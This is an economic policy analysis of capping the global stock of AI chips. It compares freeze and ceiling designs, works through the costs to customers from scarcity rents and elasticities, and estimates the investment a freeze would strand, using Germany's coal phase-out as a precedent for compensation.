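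Smaller developers and universities could lose all their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the operating stock at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the stock stopped growing and those two companies started with a 20 percent share and continued to quadruple their computing every year, they would need the entire stock within 14 months.

Even ending all research would not help customers for long. If inference uses half the stock, customers would have twice as many chips. With demand growing fourfold a year and efficiency improving 1.8 times a year, they would need all of those chips within about ten months. That time might be shorter, because research also produces more efficient small models. If the yearly efficiency gain fell from 1.8 to 1.5 times, the extra chips would last eight and a half months.

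### Five ways to set the ceiling

The next table compares five designs. It assumes that inference uses half of today's stock, that chips move from research to inference when customers need them, and that efficiency rises 1.8-fold a year.

| Design | Demand grows 2× a year | 4× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at today's stock | 6.6 years | 0.9 years | 0.4 years |
| Fixed ceiling at 5 times today's stock | 22 years | 2.9 years | 1.3 years |
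| Ceiling that starts at today's stock and doubles each year | never binds on inference | 6.6 years | 0.7 years |
| Yearly review that allows inference 3 times its measured use | never binds on inference | never binds on inference | 0.6 years |
| Separate allowance for verified inference | never binds on inference | never binds on inference | never binds on inference |

A freeze on the chip stock is the simplest cap to negotiate and inspect, because it requires no forecasts, and it slows research immediately. It also affects customers within a year unless demand is growing slowly. The first signs would be waiting lists for new rental contracts and rising rents on both old and new chips.

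A higher fixed ceiling lets companies plan, but it has no effect until the stock reaches it. If the world's stock continued to grow 2.6-fold a year, it would reach a ceiling of five times today's level in 20 months. Customers' use alone would reach that ceiling after 35 months, so the cap would restrain research without hurting commerce for only about 15 months. Permits that nobody wants to buy indicate that a ceiling is too high, and a sudden jump in rents when the stock reaches the ceiling indicates that it is too low.

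A ceiling that rises on a schedule does better if it rises at a rate close to g ÷ e, or about 2.2-fold a year in the middle scenario. With yearly doubling, the stock after five years would be 32 times today's, compared with 119 times if it grew 2.6-fold a year. That is nearly three-quarters fewer chips, with no reduction in commercial use. Supporters of a cap may still be disappointed, because the chips left for research would increase about tenfold.

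The schedule fails if demand grows faster or slower than the cap. *Plan A* allows the stock to quadruple each year, which would have restrained nothing in 2026, when the stock was growing more slowly than that. Governments could tell that the schedule is too slow if rents rise year after year, and too fast if the gap between the cap and the number of installed chips keeps growing.

A yearly review corrects such errors before they compound. Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal for adjustable production quotas uses the same principle. Reviewers could measure use with Li's Inference Performance Index, while the cap stayed in H100 equivalents (H100e).

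Once the cap binds, however, measured use understates demand. Suppose the reviewers allow inference three times the chips it used at the last review, and demand grows tenfold a year. The number of chips customers need grows 5.6-fold in the first year, but use can only triple. The second ceiling is 9 times the original use, and customers reach it in a little over three months. The third is 27 times the original use, but customers already need 31 times when it takes effect, so it binds from the first day. At each review, the reviewers would see that the allowance was fully used, but not how many customers providers had turned away.

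Companies could also run pointless work before a review to earn a larger allowance. Chips that stay busy while rental prices fall would be a sign of this. A company that needs two years to build a data centre also can't plan well around a ceiling that changes every year.

The last design exempts chips that only serve finished models from the cap. It protects commercial use however fast demand grows, so it is the best of the five if inspectors can enforce it. But they would have to check what chips compute, which a stock cap was supposed to avoid, and distinguish customers' work from a lab's own. They could compare the tokens these chips produce with the tokens customers receive, and a large surplus would suggest hidden research. A government that left the agreement could also switch the exempt chips to training, perhaps within weeks.

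### Reading the warning signs

Rental prices are the most convenient warning sign, but in 2026 they would have confused a regulator. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30 percent that year. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026) reports that the cloud company raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia models by 17 to 21 percent from October 1.

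Two weeks later, an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised rate was 29 percent higher, a gap as large as the whole price rise Epoch AI had reported. In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) showed rental prices for two closely related Nvidia chips moving in opposite directions within a week.

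A treaty that raised the cap when chip rents rose would need to name one index of transactions and average it over several months and several kinds of chip. Even then, higher electricity or memory prices could push up rents when the cap wasn't binding. Waiting lists are a useful second check, though providers can shorten them by quietly giving customers a smaller model.

### The cost of setting it wrong

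Demand might double or grow tenfold next year, so the cap needed to leave commercial use alone a year from now is uncertain by a factor of 5. If the same range applies every year, the factor is 25 after two years and 3,125 after five. This is the strongest reason to prefer yearly reviews to a long fixed cap, despite the reviews' faults.

Governments will still set some caps at the wrong level. Suppose they use the middle forecast to set a two-year cap that allows 4.9 times as many chips as inference uses now. If demand only doubles each year, customers will need 1.2 times as many chips as now, and the cap will allow four times what they need. If demand grows tenfold each year, they will need 31 times as many and get less than a sixth of that. Most of this shortage would have happened without a cap, because the stock could have supplied only about 13.5 times present use even if every chip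 went to customers.

Customers quickly notice when a ceiling is too low, because prices rise, answers get worse and queues grow longer. A ceiling that is too high doesn't harm them in these ways, but it adds risk by allowing research that the cap was meant to prevent. People disagree enormously about the size of that risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a ceiling that is too low costs $100 billion a year, and that the disaster supporters fear would destroy one year of world output, a little over $100 trillion. If the two mistakes are equally likely, governments should lean towards the lower ceiling when the higher one adds more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of disaster. The added risk could be far below that threshold if even the lower ceiling permits most of the dangerous training.

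A cap set too low is also easier to correct than one set too high. Governments can raise a cap with a vote, while lowering one means taking chips away from owners who have paid for them. That favours starting low and raising the cap quickly, provided that customers don't run out of capacity in the meantime. If new chips take three months to install, a cap kept at least 55 percent above current inference needs would cover the delay, even with demand growing tenfold a year.

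## Pricing the shortfall in growth, cloud exports and everyday use

Once a cap binds, an analyst can estimate how many chips are missing, but still has to work out what they would have been worth. The simplest method is to take the rent companies pay for a chip and estimate how far it would have to rise before customers wanted only as many chips as the cap allows.

Suppose Ruritania freezes its stock when 600,000 chips serve customers, and customers would otherwise use 1.2 million. Each chip rents for $20,000 a year, or about $2.28 an hour, which just covers the cost of supplying it plus a normal profit. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1 percent. For large changes:

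new rent = old rent × (chips wanted ÷ chips allowed)^(1 ÷ elasticity)

With an elasticity of 1, the rent doubles to $40,000. Customers still pay $24 billion a year but get half as much for it. Owners receive an extra $12 billion for the same 600,000 chips. This extra income is scarcity rent, a transfer from users to owners, and it doesn't make Ruritania as a whole poorer if the owners are Ruritanian.

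The real loss comes from the work the missing chips would have done. Customers would have valued the first missing chip at almost $40,000 a year and the last at $20,000. The total for all 600,000 is $24 billion × ln(2), or $16.6 billion. But Ruritania saves the $12 billion it would have spent supplying those chips, so the net loss is $4.6 billion.

The result depends heavily on the elasticity:

| Elasticity | New rent per chip | Scarcity rent (a transfer) | Net loss |
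|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $28,000 | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| 1 | $40,000 | $12 billion | $4.6 billion |
| 0.5 | $80,000 | $36 billion | $12 billion |

These figures assume that the chips go to whoever will pay most. If providers keep the old price and use queues or usage limits, the loss is larger. Suppose two firms want the same $20,000 chip, whose work is worth $21,000 a year to one and $50,000 to the other. Raising the price would turn away the first firm, at a net loss of $1,000, while a coin toss would be equally likely to turn away either firm, at an average net loss of $15,500.

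### How users respond to price

The best evidence on elasticity comes from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They used data from OpenRouter, where several companies often sell access to the same model, and compared daily changes in each company's price with the tokens it sold. Their preferred estimates are just above 1.

The elasticity of the whole market is probably lower. A customer whose provider raises its price can buy the same model from a competitor, but when a cap makes every provider more expensive, the customer can only pay more, use less or choose a weaker model. The paper also warns that its analysis could not fully separate the effect of prices on demand from the effect of demand on prices.

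The response appears stronger in figures from autumn 2026. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price per token fell 39 percent in a month while spending rose 8 percent. If the lower price caused all the extra use, the elasticity was about 1.2. But use was already growing quickly, and the average price also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, so the true figure is probably lower.

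Elasticity also differs between users. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a paper on financial contracts for tokens, predicts that independent developers will be very sensitive to price, chatbot users moderately so, and companies that have built AI into their products much less. It predicts that demand will be least sensitive for systems that need answers continuously, such as driverless cars and medical diagnosis. As the last two groups grow, a shortage of the same size will raise prices more, as happens in electricity markets. An elasticity between 0.5 and 1 therefore seems reasonable for the first year or two of a cap. Over time, companies could redesign their products to use less computing.

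### Prices and rationing in 2026

The 2026 shortage gives some idea of how a binding cap would work, although the supply of chips was still growing fast. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38 percent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause of the roughly 30 percent rise it reported in May.

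Rents for newer chips continued to rise. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives two rental indices for Nvidia's B200. Over the three months to early December, one rose from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour and the other from $5.52 to $6.62. The evidence of a glut in late November is harder to reconcile with these figures. Parekh reports that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, from $15.50 to about $11 an hour. But $11 is above both indices, so SpaceX may have been asking too much.

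Scarcity rent accounts for only part of the 30 percent increase. Memory prices rose four- to fivefold in the year to early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs rose.

Rental prices rose less for longer contracts. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese news item, reports that between May and November the price of renting an Nvidia B200 rose 28 percent on the spot market, 22 percent on a 12-month contract and 14 percent on a 24-month contract. Renters apparently expected the shortage to ease as factories delivered more chips. Under a lasting cap they could not expect this, and prices for long contracts could rise as much as those for short ones, or more.

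Small renters had the most trouble finding chips. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 older Nvidia chips, half the providers it asked had sold out, and customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September. Some renters paid $14 an hour for a B200 that Amazon could take back at short notice. Large AI labs were better protected because they had signed four- or five-year contracts and renewed older ones.

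Ordinary users mostly faced limits or weaker models. According to Scientific American, Anthropic made its smaller Sonnet model the default for users and lowered its coding tool's default reasoning level. Heim told the magazine that AI companies currently prefer usage limits to higher prices so that everyone can still use the product. If they also relied on usage limits under a chip cap, they would turn away some high-value work too, as in the coin toss.

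Token prices fell in the same year that rents rose. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. AI companies and their investors therefore absorbed much of the rise in rents. They could not do so for long under a tight cap, because a company that wins customers by cutting prices needs more chips to serve them.

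### What a chip earns and what its users gain

Revenue provides a rough check on the $20,000 rent. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $9 billion a year at the end of 2025, when the company used about 1.19 million H100e. If a third of that capacity served customers, each H100e serving them brought in about $23,000 a year. But cloud companies also run Anthropic's models on chips not counted in the 1.19 million, perhaps equal to another quarter of that number. If the $9 billion includes those sales, revenue per H100e serving customers falls to about $13,000 a year.

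It was probably higher by spring 2026. In the earlier example, computing cost 40 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, an H100e that cost $20,000 a year brought in $50,000. The estimates differ too much to rely on, but they suggest that $20,000 is the right order of magnitude.

Revenue understates what users gain, because most users would have been willing to pay more than they did, and many chatbot users pay nothing. When prices fall, the benefit can grow a lot while revenue hardly changes. In November 2026, for example, customers bought 79 percent more tokens but spent only 8 percent more.

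Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to its users and what they pay for it. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much money they would accept to go without generative AI for a month. The average was $98, which comes to about $97 billion for all American users in 2024. A cap would destroy only part of that surplus, since people could still ask small models simple questions.

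SemiAnalysis makes a much stronger claim for business use, that AI tools return 5 to 10 times what they cost. The firm bases this partly on its own heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and it sells research to investors in the industry. Even if the claim is right, it describes the average return, while a cap would first remove the least valuable uses. A company that still gained five dollars from the last dollar it spent on AI would keep buying more. But the companies that use AI most are slowing their spending fastest, according to Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp whom Phillips interviewed. Their last dollar probably returns little more than a dollar.

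Evidence on productivity also suggests moderate gains. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that an AI assistant helped customer-support staff resolve 15 percent more problems per hour, with the largest gains among beginners. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports, from a survey of American workers, that users of generative AI saved 5.4 percent of their working hours. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, the saving could raise productivity by 1.1 percent, or over $300 billion a year. Both studies measured much weaker systems than those of late 2026.

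### A sudden fall in investment and a slow loss of productivity

A cap would affect GDP in two ways, on very different timescales. The first is through investment. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related investment added about one percentage point to US growth in the first three quarters of 2025. This was almost 40 percent of all growth, and more than IT investment contributed at the height of the dot-com boom. In 2026, Epoch AI expected the industry's investment to approach $1 trillion a year, equivalent to about 3 percent of US GDP, although companies spend some of it abroad.

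Growth depends on how much investment changes from one year to the next. Suppose a country's AI investment equals 3 percent of its GDP, and two-thirds of that goes to imported chips and equipment, which add nothing to domestic output. If the investment grew by 70 percent, as it recently has at the largest cloud companies, it would add 0.7 percentage points to growth (3 × 0.7 × ⅓). If a freeze cut it by 80 percent instead, it would subtract 0.8 points. Growth that year would be 1.5 points lower than without the freeze, enough to cause a recession in a country that was already growing slowly.

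But investment can fall by that amount only once. Builders and engineers would gradually find other work, and the central bank could lower interest rates to help. The investment figure also measures a country's loss poorly, because it includes the cost of building data centres but not what people do with them.

The second effect comes from using less AI, and it grows over the years. If a cap lowered productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points a year, output would be 0.2 percent lower after one year and 1 percent lower after five. The losses over those five years would add up to 3 percent of one year's output (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1.0), twice the first-year loss from investment.

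Economists disagree about how fast AI will raise productivity, so the example's 0.2 points could easily be wrong. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 points a year. On that estimate, even a cap that removed the entire gain would cost a third as much as in the example. But Acemoglu assumed that AI would take over only about 5 percent of the economy's tasks in that time, which looks too low now that agents can do a day's programming on their own.

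Adding these GDP losses to the losses calculated from rents would count the same losses twice. If a firm produces less because it can't afford AI, the amount it would have paid for the missing chips already reflects its lost output.

### When the customer is abroad

If a cap counts chips by location, foreign customers' work uses up the host country's allowance. A customer's own country could face a shortage even with an unused allowance, because it has no data centre to put the chips in.

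Good figures for the size of this trade are scarce. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on OpenRouter, finds that North America accounted for less than half of spending for most of the period it covers. Asia's share rose from about 13 to 31 percent, and Europe's was usually between the mid-teens and low twenties. If Anthropic's customers were spread in the same way, the company alone would have been exporting over $22 billion a year in May 2026. OpenRouter mainly serves developers and its customers may be unusually international, so Anthropic's actual exports could be well below that.

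The United States recently restricted data centres that serve Chinese customers. The head of one cloud company, quoted by Сизов, estimated that cutting off these customers might return 1 gigawatt of computing capacity to the market. If all of that power went to GB200s and their supporting equipment, it would supply about 1.2 million H100e, worth $24 billion a year at an annual $20,000 each. Short-term rents dipped once when the rules took effect, and the research head of another price index saw no lasting effect on demand. Other customers apparently took up the capacity quickly, so the sellers lost little, but the Chinese companies lost their access.

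A cap would divide the losses just as unevenly. In the Ruritanian example with an elasticity of 1, users lose $16.6 billion a year and chip owners gain $12 billion. If half the users are foreign and all the owners are Ruritanian, foreigners lose $8.3 billion and Ruritania gains $3.7 billion, because its owners gain more than its own users lose. A country that hosts many data centres could therefore profit from a cap, much as an oil exporter profits when all producers cut output. This works only if other countries are capped too, since foreign customers would otherwise rent chips elsewhere.

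Foreign customers would do even worse if Ruritania's government told providers to serve Ruritanians first. The 600,000 chips would then be just enough for domestic users, who would pay the old price, and foreigners would get nothing. A country that runs its hospitals or tax offices on foreign AI services would have good reason to fear such an order. Such a country could build its own data centres, but only if the treaty allowed it more than the few chips it already holds.

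### What one freeze would cost

If an agreement froze every country's stock at the end of 2026, the United States would have about 38 million H100e, half of them serving customers. If demand then grew fourfold in a year and efficiency 1.8-fold, those customers would need about 42 million H100e instead of 19 million. Without a freeze, the American stock could reach 99 million by then, so the freeze would cause the whole shortage.

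The low estimate assumes that labs move 14 million H100e from research to serving customers. It uses a yearly cost of $10,000 per H100e, because new chips provide more than twice as much computing per dollar as the H100. The high estimate assumes that labs keep more of their chips for research and that each H100e costs $20,000 a year. For every dollar of lost services, it also adds a guess of 50 cents for lost benefits to people other than the buyer, such as patients whose doctors would have had more time for them.

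| One year after the freeze | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| H100e that customers would use without it | 42 million | 42 million |
| H100e that customers have | 33 million | 28 million |
| Yearly cost of supplying one H100e | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Elasticity of demand | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rent per H100e under the freeze | $12,700 | $45,000 |
| Scarcity rent (a transfer) | $90 billion | $700 billion |
| Value of lost services | $101 billion | $420 billion |
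| Supply costs saved | $90 billion | $280 billion |
| Wider benefits lost | none | $210 billion |
| **Annual cost** | **$11 billion** | **$350 billion** |

The annual cost of the cap is the value of the lost services, minus what it would have cost to supply them, plus any wider benefits lost. It includes losses to foreign customers. For comparison, $11 billion is less than 0.04 percent of US GDP and $350 billion is about 1 percent.

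The high estimate is a stretch because it implies that without a freeze, customers would spend $840 billion a year on American inference chips alone, which is close to everything the industry invested in 2026. If each H100e cost $10,000 a year and nothing else changed, the estimate would fall to $175 billion.

Both estimates leave out the research that labs would give up. If that research was worth 50 percent more than its computing cost, each million H100e taken from research would add $5 billion to $10 billion a year to the cost of a cap. Supporters of a cap would count some of that loss as a benefit. The estimates also assume that chips go to the highest bidder, so usage limits like those of 2026 would raise the cost. Losses on unfinished data centres would add to it further.

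Demand growth affects the cost more than any of these assumptions. If demand only doubled in the first year, customers would need about 21 million H100e, and they would lose nothing because labs could meet that need by moving a few research chips to customer work. If demand quadrupled in the first year and again in the second, customers would want 94 million H100e. Even on the low assumptions, the annual cost would then rise from $11 billion to about $370 billion, because the freeze would by then cut off work that customers valued at far more than it cost.

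## Investment that a cap would strand

The estimates of $11 billion to $350 billion a year assume that a freeze saves the full cost of every chip it stops companies from installing. The saving would be smaller at first, because companies have already paid for buildings, power supplies and chips that they could no longer use as planned. Economists call an investment stranded when a change in the rules leaves it worth much less than it cost.

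### What companies have spent and promised

The combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft passed $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the full year, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. Bogaart and colleagues projected nearly the same path in June. Some of this money has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion that quarter.

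Contracts commit the companies to much more. Sean (2026), in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, collected these figures from their filings for the end of September:

| Company | Purchase commitments | Leases that have not yet begun |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $924 billion | $131 billion |
| Meta | $455 billion | $356 billion |
| Amazon | $160 billion for property and equipment | $165 billion |

The companies count differently, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Where a contract leaves the price or volume open, Alphabet's long-term figures use the maximum and Amazon's use the minimum. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the Federal Reserve found about $3 trillion of AI commitments that seven companies do not record as debt on their balance sheets.

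Announced capacity is larger still, but it is a weaker guide to what a cap would strand, because no investment is lost if nobody has yet spent money on the plan. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's commitments at about 30 gigawatts, some sixteen times what it was using at the end of that year.

Until recently the largest companies paid for most of their data centres out of profits, but they are increasingly borrowing. Moltzen (2026), in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge*, calculates that Amazon spent $35 billion more on property and equipment in one quarter than its operations brought in. Alphabet's quarterly filing, *GOOG 10 Q Q2 2026* (2026), shows its long-term debt doubling to $101 billion in six months. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives the Federal Reserve's count of debt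 issued for advanced computing, which passed $680 billion by October, up from $130 billion in all of 2023. It also cites an estimate that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would sell $228 billion to $296 billion of bonds in 2026. That equals 31 to 41 percent of the first four companies' planned spending, and a smaller share of the spending of all five.

Unfinished work is a better measure of what a freeze would strand than the $3 trillion figure, because cancelling an order that a supplier hasn't started wastes nothing, although the buyer and the supplier may fight over who pays. Alphabet had $79 billion of assets not yet in service at the end of 2025 and, by Sean's account, $145 billion nine months later, which is nearly three-quarters of its planned spending for 2026. If the other three companies have the same ratio of unfinished work to planned spending, the four together have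 about $530 billion of unfinished work.

### Which assets gain and which lose

A cap makes chips already running more valuable, because their owners collect the scarcity rent. Nearly all assets not yet in service lose value, though some have other uses.

| Asset | Effect of a freeze | Where most of the effect falls |
|---|---|---|
| Installed AI chips | Value rises | United States, which has about 72 percent of the computing power |
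| Unfinished data centres | Value falls, but ordinary computing can use some | United States, and countries that host foreign-owned data centres |
| Power plants and grid connections | Value falls less where other customers need electricity | The same places |
| Orders for AI chips | Shrink to replacements, or to nothing | United States (design) and Taiwan (manufacturing) |
| Chip factories and their machinery | Value falls, but phone and computer chips can fill some lines | Taiwan, China and the Netherlands |
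| Memory factories | Value falls, but phones and computers can take some output | South Korea and the United States |

The United States has both gains and losses in this table, while Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have almost only losses, because they supply the industry but own few of the chips that would gain value. Scher and colleagues list about 900,000 employees at ten leading hardware companies. Samsung and SK Hynix, both Korean, employ 310,000 of them, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC employs 84,000, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, employs 44,000. Most of these people would keep their jobs, since the companies also make or equip factories for many other products. But the South Korean government would have to explain why its workers should bear losses while American cloud companies earn more from the chips they already have.

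A freeze would also strand factories in China, which has been building its own chip industry to replace Nvidia's products. The new factories would lose much of their market before they had recovered their cost.

A cap could leave companies bound for decades to contracts for electricity they no longer need. Alphabet's agreements run for up to 26 years, with obligations until 2054. Most require the company to pay for a minimum amount of energy even if it doesn't use it, and to pay substantial fees if it ends the contract. Where the local grid is short of power, Alphabet could probably resell most of the electricity. But a developer's gas plant beside a remote site, without a strong grid connection, might have no other customer.

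### A data centre half built

Suppose a Ruritanian company is building a $10 billion data centre when a freeze begins. It planned to spend $6.5 billion on servers and networking and $3.5 billion on the building and its power supply, the same split that Google reported for its recent spending. The company has spent $5 billion so far, $4 billion from lenders and $1 billion of its own. Most of this has gone into the building, because construction comes first. The resale values below are guesses.

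| | Spent | Resale if the cap permits replacement | Resale if it forbids replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land, building and grid connection | $3.0 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Chips delivered but not installed | $1.0 billion | $0.8 billion | none |
| Deposits on further chips | $1.0 billion | none | none |
| **Total** | **$5.0 billion** | **$2.3 billion** | **$1.5 billion** |
| Debt outstanding | | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
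| **Lenders' loss** | | **$1.7 billion** | **$2.5 billion** |

The company also loses its own $1 billion. The total loss is $2.7 billion if owners elsewhere may replace old chips, because they will buy the delivered ones. It rises to $3.5 billion if nobody may install a new chip, because then nobody in a participating country has a use for them. Even selling them for parts could be difficult, because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans the resale of components from discarded chips without special permission.

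An exemption would turn the company's $2.7 billion loss into a gain of at least $2.7 billion. Under the low estimate of a freeze's effects, rents rise by 27 percent. If the company spends the other $5 billion and opens on time, its data centre is then worth at least $12.7 billion, provided the cap lasts as long as the chips. Permission to finish is therefore worth at least $5.4 billion, more than everyone has spent on the site so far, so the company would lobby for an exemption.

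If the four largest companies lost 54 to 70 percent of their $530 billion of unfinished assets, as in this example, the one-time loss would be about $290 billion to $370 billion. Many of these assets are probably servers only weeks away from use, so a treaty that counted delivered chips as part of the existing stock would greatly reduce the loss. The estimate excludes smaller developers and the suppliers' factories.

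Real projects divide the loss in more complicated ways. 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal analysis, describes Hyperion, Meta's unfinished data centre in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own most of it, and the project has sold about $27 billion of bonds. Meta plans to rent the site from 2029, initially for four years, with options to stay for 20. If it leaves early, it must compensate the bondholders for their losses. Meta thinks this is unlikely and records no liability for it. If a freeze prevented Hyperion from opening with its chips, the contract's wording would determine whether Meta or the bondholders bore the loss.

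### Chips wear out, and most are new

Google assumes that servers last six years and data centres seven to 40. If AI chips last four to six years and their ages are spread evenly, owners replace a sixth to a quarter of them each year. For a world stock of 53 million H100e, that is 9 to 13 million H100e a year, or 27 to 40 percent of estimated sales in 2026. A cap that permits replacement would apparently preserve about a third of the chip industry's AI business.

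But the chips' ages are not spread evenly. Buyers acquired about 33 million of those 53 million H100e in 2026 and 13 million in 2025. If every chip lasted five years, only about 7 million H100e would wear out between 2027 and 2029. Factories would then sell a little over 2 million H100e a year, 7 percent of their 2026 sales, and many production lines would close long before the large replacement orders arrived in 2031.

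Owners could prevent this by replacing chips early. They would have good reason to, since newer chips do much more agentic work per H100e. If they replaced a fifth of the stock each year, factories would keep about 32 percent of their 2026 sales. But under a cap measured in H100e, owners would need fewer chips each year to replace the same share. If speed per chip rose by half each year, they would need only 30 percent as many after three years.

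If owners could not replace old chips, a freeze would gradually become a ban. On the same assumption that chips last five years, the world would have 46 million H100e at the end of 2029, 33 million a year later and none by the end of 2031. In practice the decline would be more gradual, since some chips fail early and owners would respond to scarcity by repairing the others and running them for longer. Supporters who want AI computing to shrink may welcome this, but customers would face a growing shortage even if demand stayed flat.

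### How losses become opposition

The large cloud companies have mixed interests. On the low estimate, owners of American chips would collect $90 billion a year in scarcity rent. If the four companies received all of it, they would recover their stranded investment in about four years. They might accept a cap that protected their existing chips and let them complete projects already under way. Chip designers, data-centre developers and newcomers with many orders but few installed chips would have little reason to compromise.

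Lenders would oppose a sudden freeze too. EconoTimes reports that the Federal Reserve expects a reversal of the AI boom could cause losses at pension funds, insurers, mutual funds, private lenders and banks. A pension fund manager can tell a legislator how many of the fund's members live in the legislator's district. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts the figure in its title as the combined exposure of the largest American banks. That total includes loans to profitable technology companies and utilities, most of which would survive a freeze, so the banks' likely losses are far smaller.

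Chip designers would bear some of the losses. According to Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese report on the Federal Reserve's findings, GPU makers often guarantee the resale value of chips that smaller companies use as collateral for loans. A freeze would raise the price of chips already in use, so guarantees on those would cost the designers nothing, but they would have to pay out on chips that nobody could install, just as their sales collapsed.

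A cap could also reduce local governments' tax revenue. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres, gets roughly a third of its general revenue from them, largely through a tax on computer equipment. The taxable value of a server falls quickly with age, so a ban on replacing servers would reduce the county's income even if every data centre stayed open.

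Owners could also go to court. The Fifth Amendment lets the US government take private property for public use only if it pays just compensation. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States might use this power to consolidate chips in monitored facilities, but their draft wouldn't require the government to own the chips. Large data centres could stay where they are in private hands, and owners of smaller groups of chips could keep using them remotely after moving them. Compensation might then cover little more than moving costs and lost time.

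Buying the chips outright would be much more expensive. If an H100 costs $30,000 and recent chips offer 2.3 times as much computing per dollar, America's 38 million H100e would cost about $500 billion for the chips alone. A cap that only forbids new chips may require no compensation, since American courts treat limits on the use of property more leniently than seizure. Companies would sue anyway, and foreign investors might bring claims under investment treaties.

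### What Germany paid to close coal plants

Germany's Coal Phase-Out Act of 2020 set a deadline of 2038 at the latest for ending coal power and compensated the owners of coal plants. The government negotiated payments of €2.6 billion to RWE and up to €1.75 billion to LEAG, which both burn lignite, a soft brown coal. The European Commission did not approve RWE's payment under state-aid rules until December 2023.

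Owners of most hard-coal plants had to compete for compensation by bidding the amount they would accept to close. The government took the lowest bids, adjusted for the emissions each closure would save. In the first auction it paid €317 million to retire 4.8 gigawatts. The maximum price started at €165,000 per megawatt and fell in later rounds. After the last auction, the government could order closures without paying, so owners who waited for a better offer risked getting nothing.

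The auctions were cheap partly because many of the plants were old or losing money. One newer plant, Moorburg in Hamburg, opened in 2015 and cost about €3 billion. Its owner could have received at most about €264 million, less than a tenth of that. The chips alone in a one-gigawatt AI data centre cost about $16 billion, roughly 80 times the highest price Germany offered per gigawatt. The owner of a profitable new data centre would not voluntarily accept such a price.

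Germany also promised coal regions up to €40 billion, more than nine times what it agreed to pay the two lignite companies. Taiwan and South Korea might expect similar help, but under a chip treaty that money would have to come from other countries.

### Notice, exemptions and buyouts

A notice period lets companies finish their projects and cancel orders cheaply, but it also lets the stock grow. At 2.6-fold growth a year, one year's notice would turn 53 million H100e into 138 million before the freeze began. Even 120 days, the time Scher and colleagues give governments to register and consolidate their chips, would add 37 percent. Companies would probably build faster than usual during the notice period, since each chip they installed before the deadline would earn scarcity rent afterwards. Factory capacity would limit how fast they could build, but buyers could pay for overtime and take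 chips meant for later projects.

An exemption for projects under way avoids waste at the sites that qualify, but its effect on the cap depends heavily on what counts as under way. If a signed contract were enough, and half of Alphabet's $924 billion in commitments went to chips at about $13,000 per H100e, Alphabet alone could add 35 million H100e, nearly as much as the whole United States has. Physical progress is a safer test. Inspectors could check whether a building had a roof and a working power connection, and whether its chips had left the factory.

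Buyouts keep the stock lower than either alternative. The Washington Naval Treaty made governments scrap unfinished warships that they owned, but under a chip cap they would have to pay private companies and their lenders. If governments promised to refund all spending up to the day of the freeze, companies would have no reason to slow down while diplomats negotiated. Governments could instead refund, say, 80 percent of what a company had spent before a cut-off date and none of what it spent later.

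The cut-off would work best if governments set it at or before the first public announcement of talks. Companies that expected an agreement could still build early, and those that invested between the cut-off and the treaty's signature would have the strongest legal complaint. In 2016 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that nuclear operators deserved compensation for some investments they made in the few months between the government extending their plants' lives and reversing that decision.

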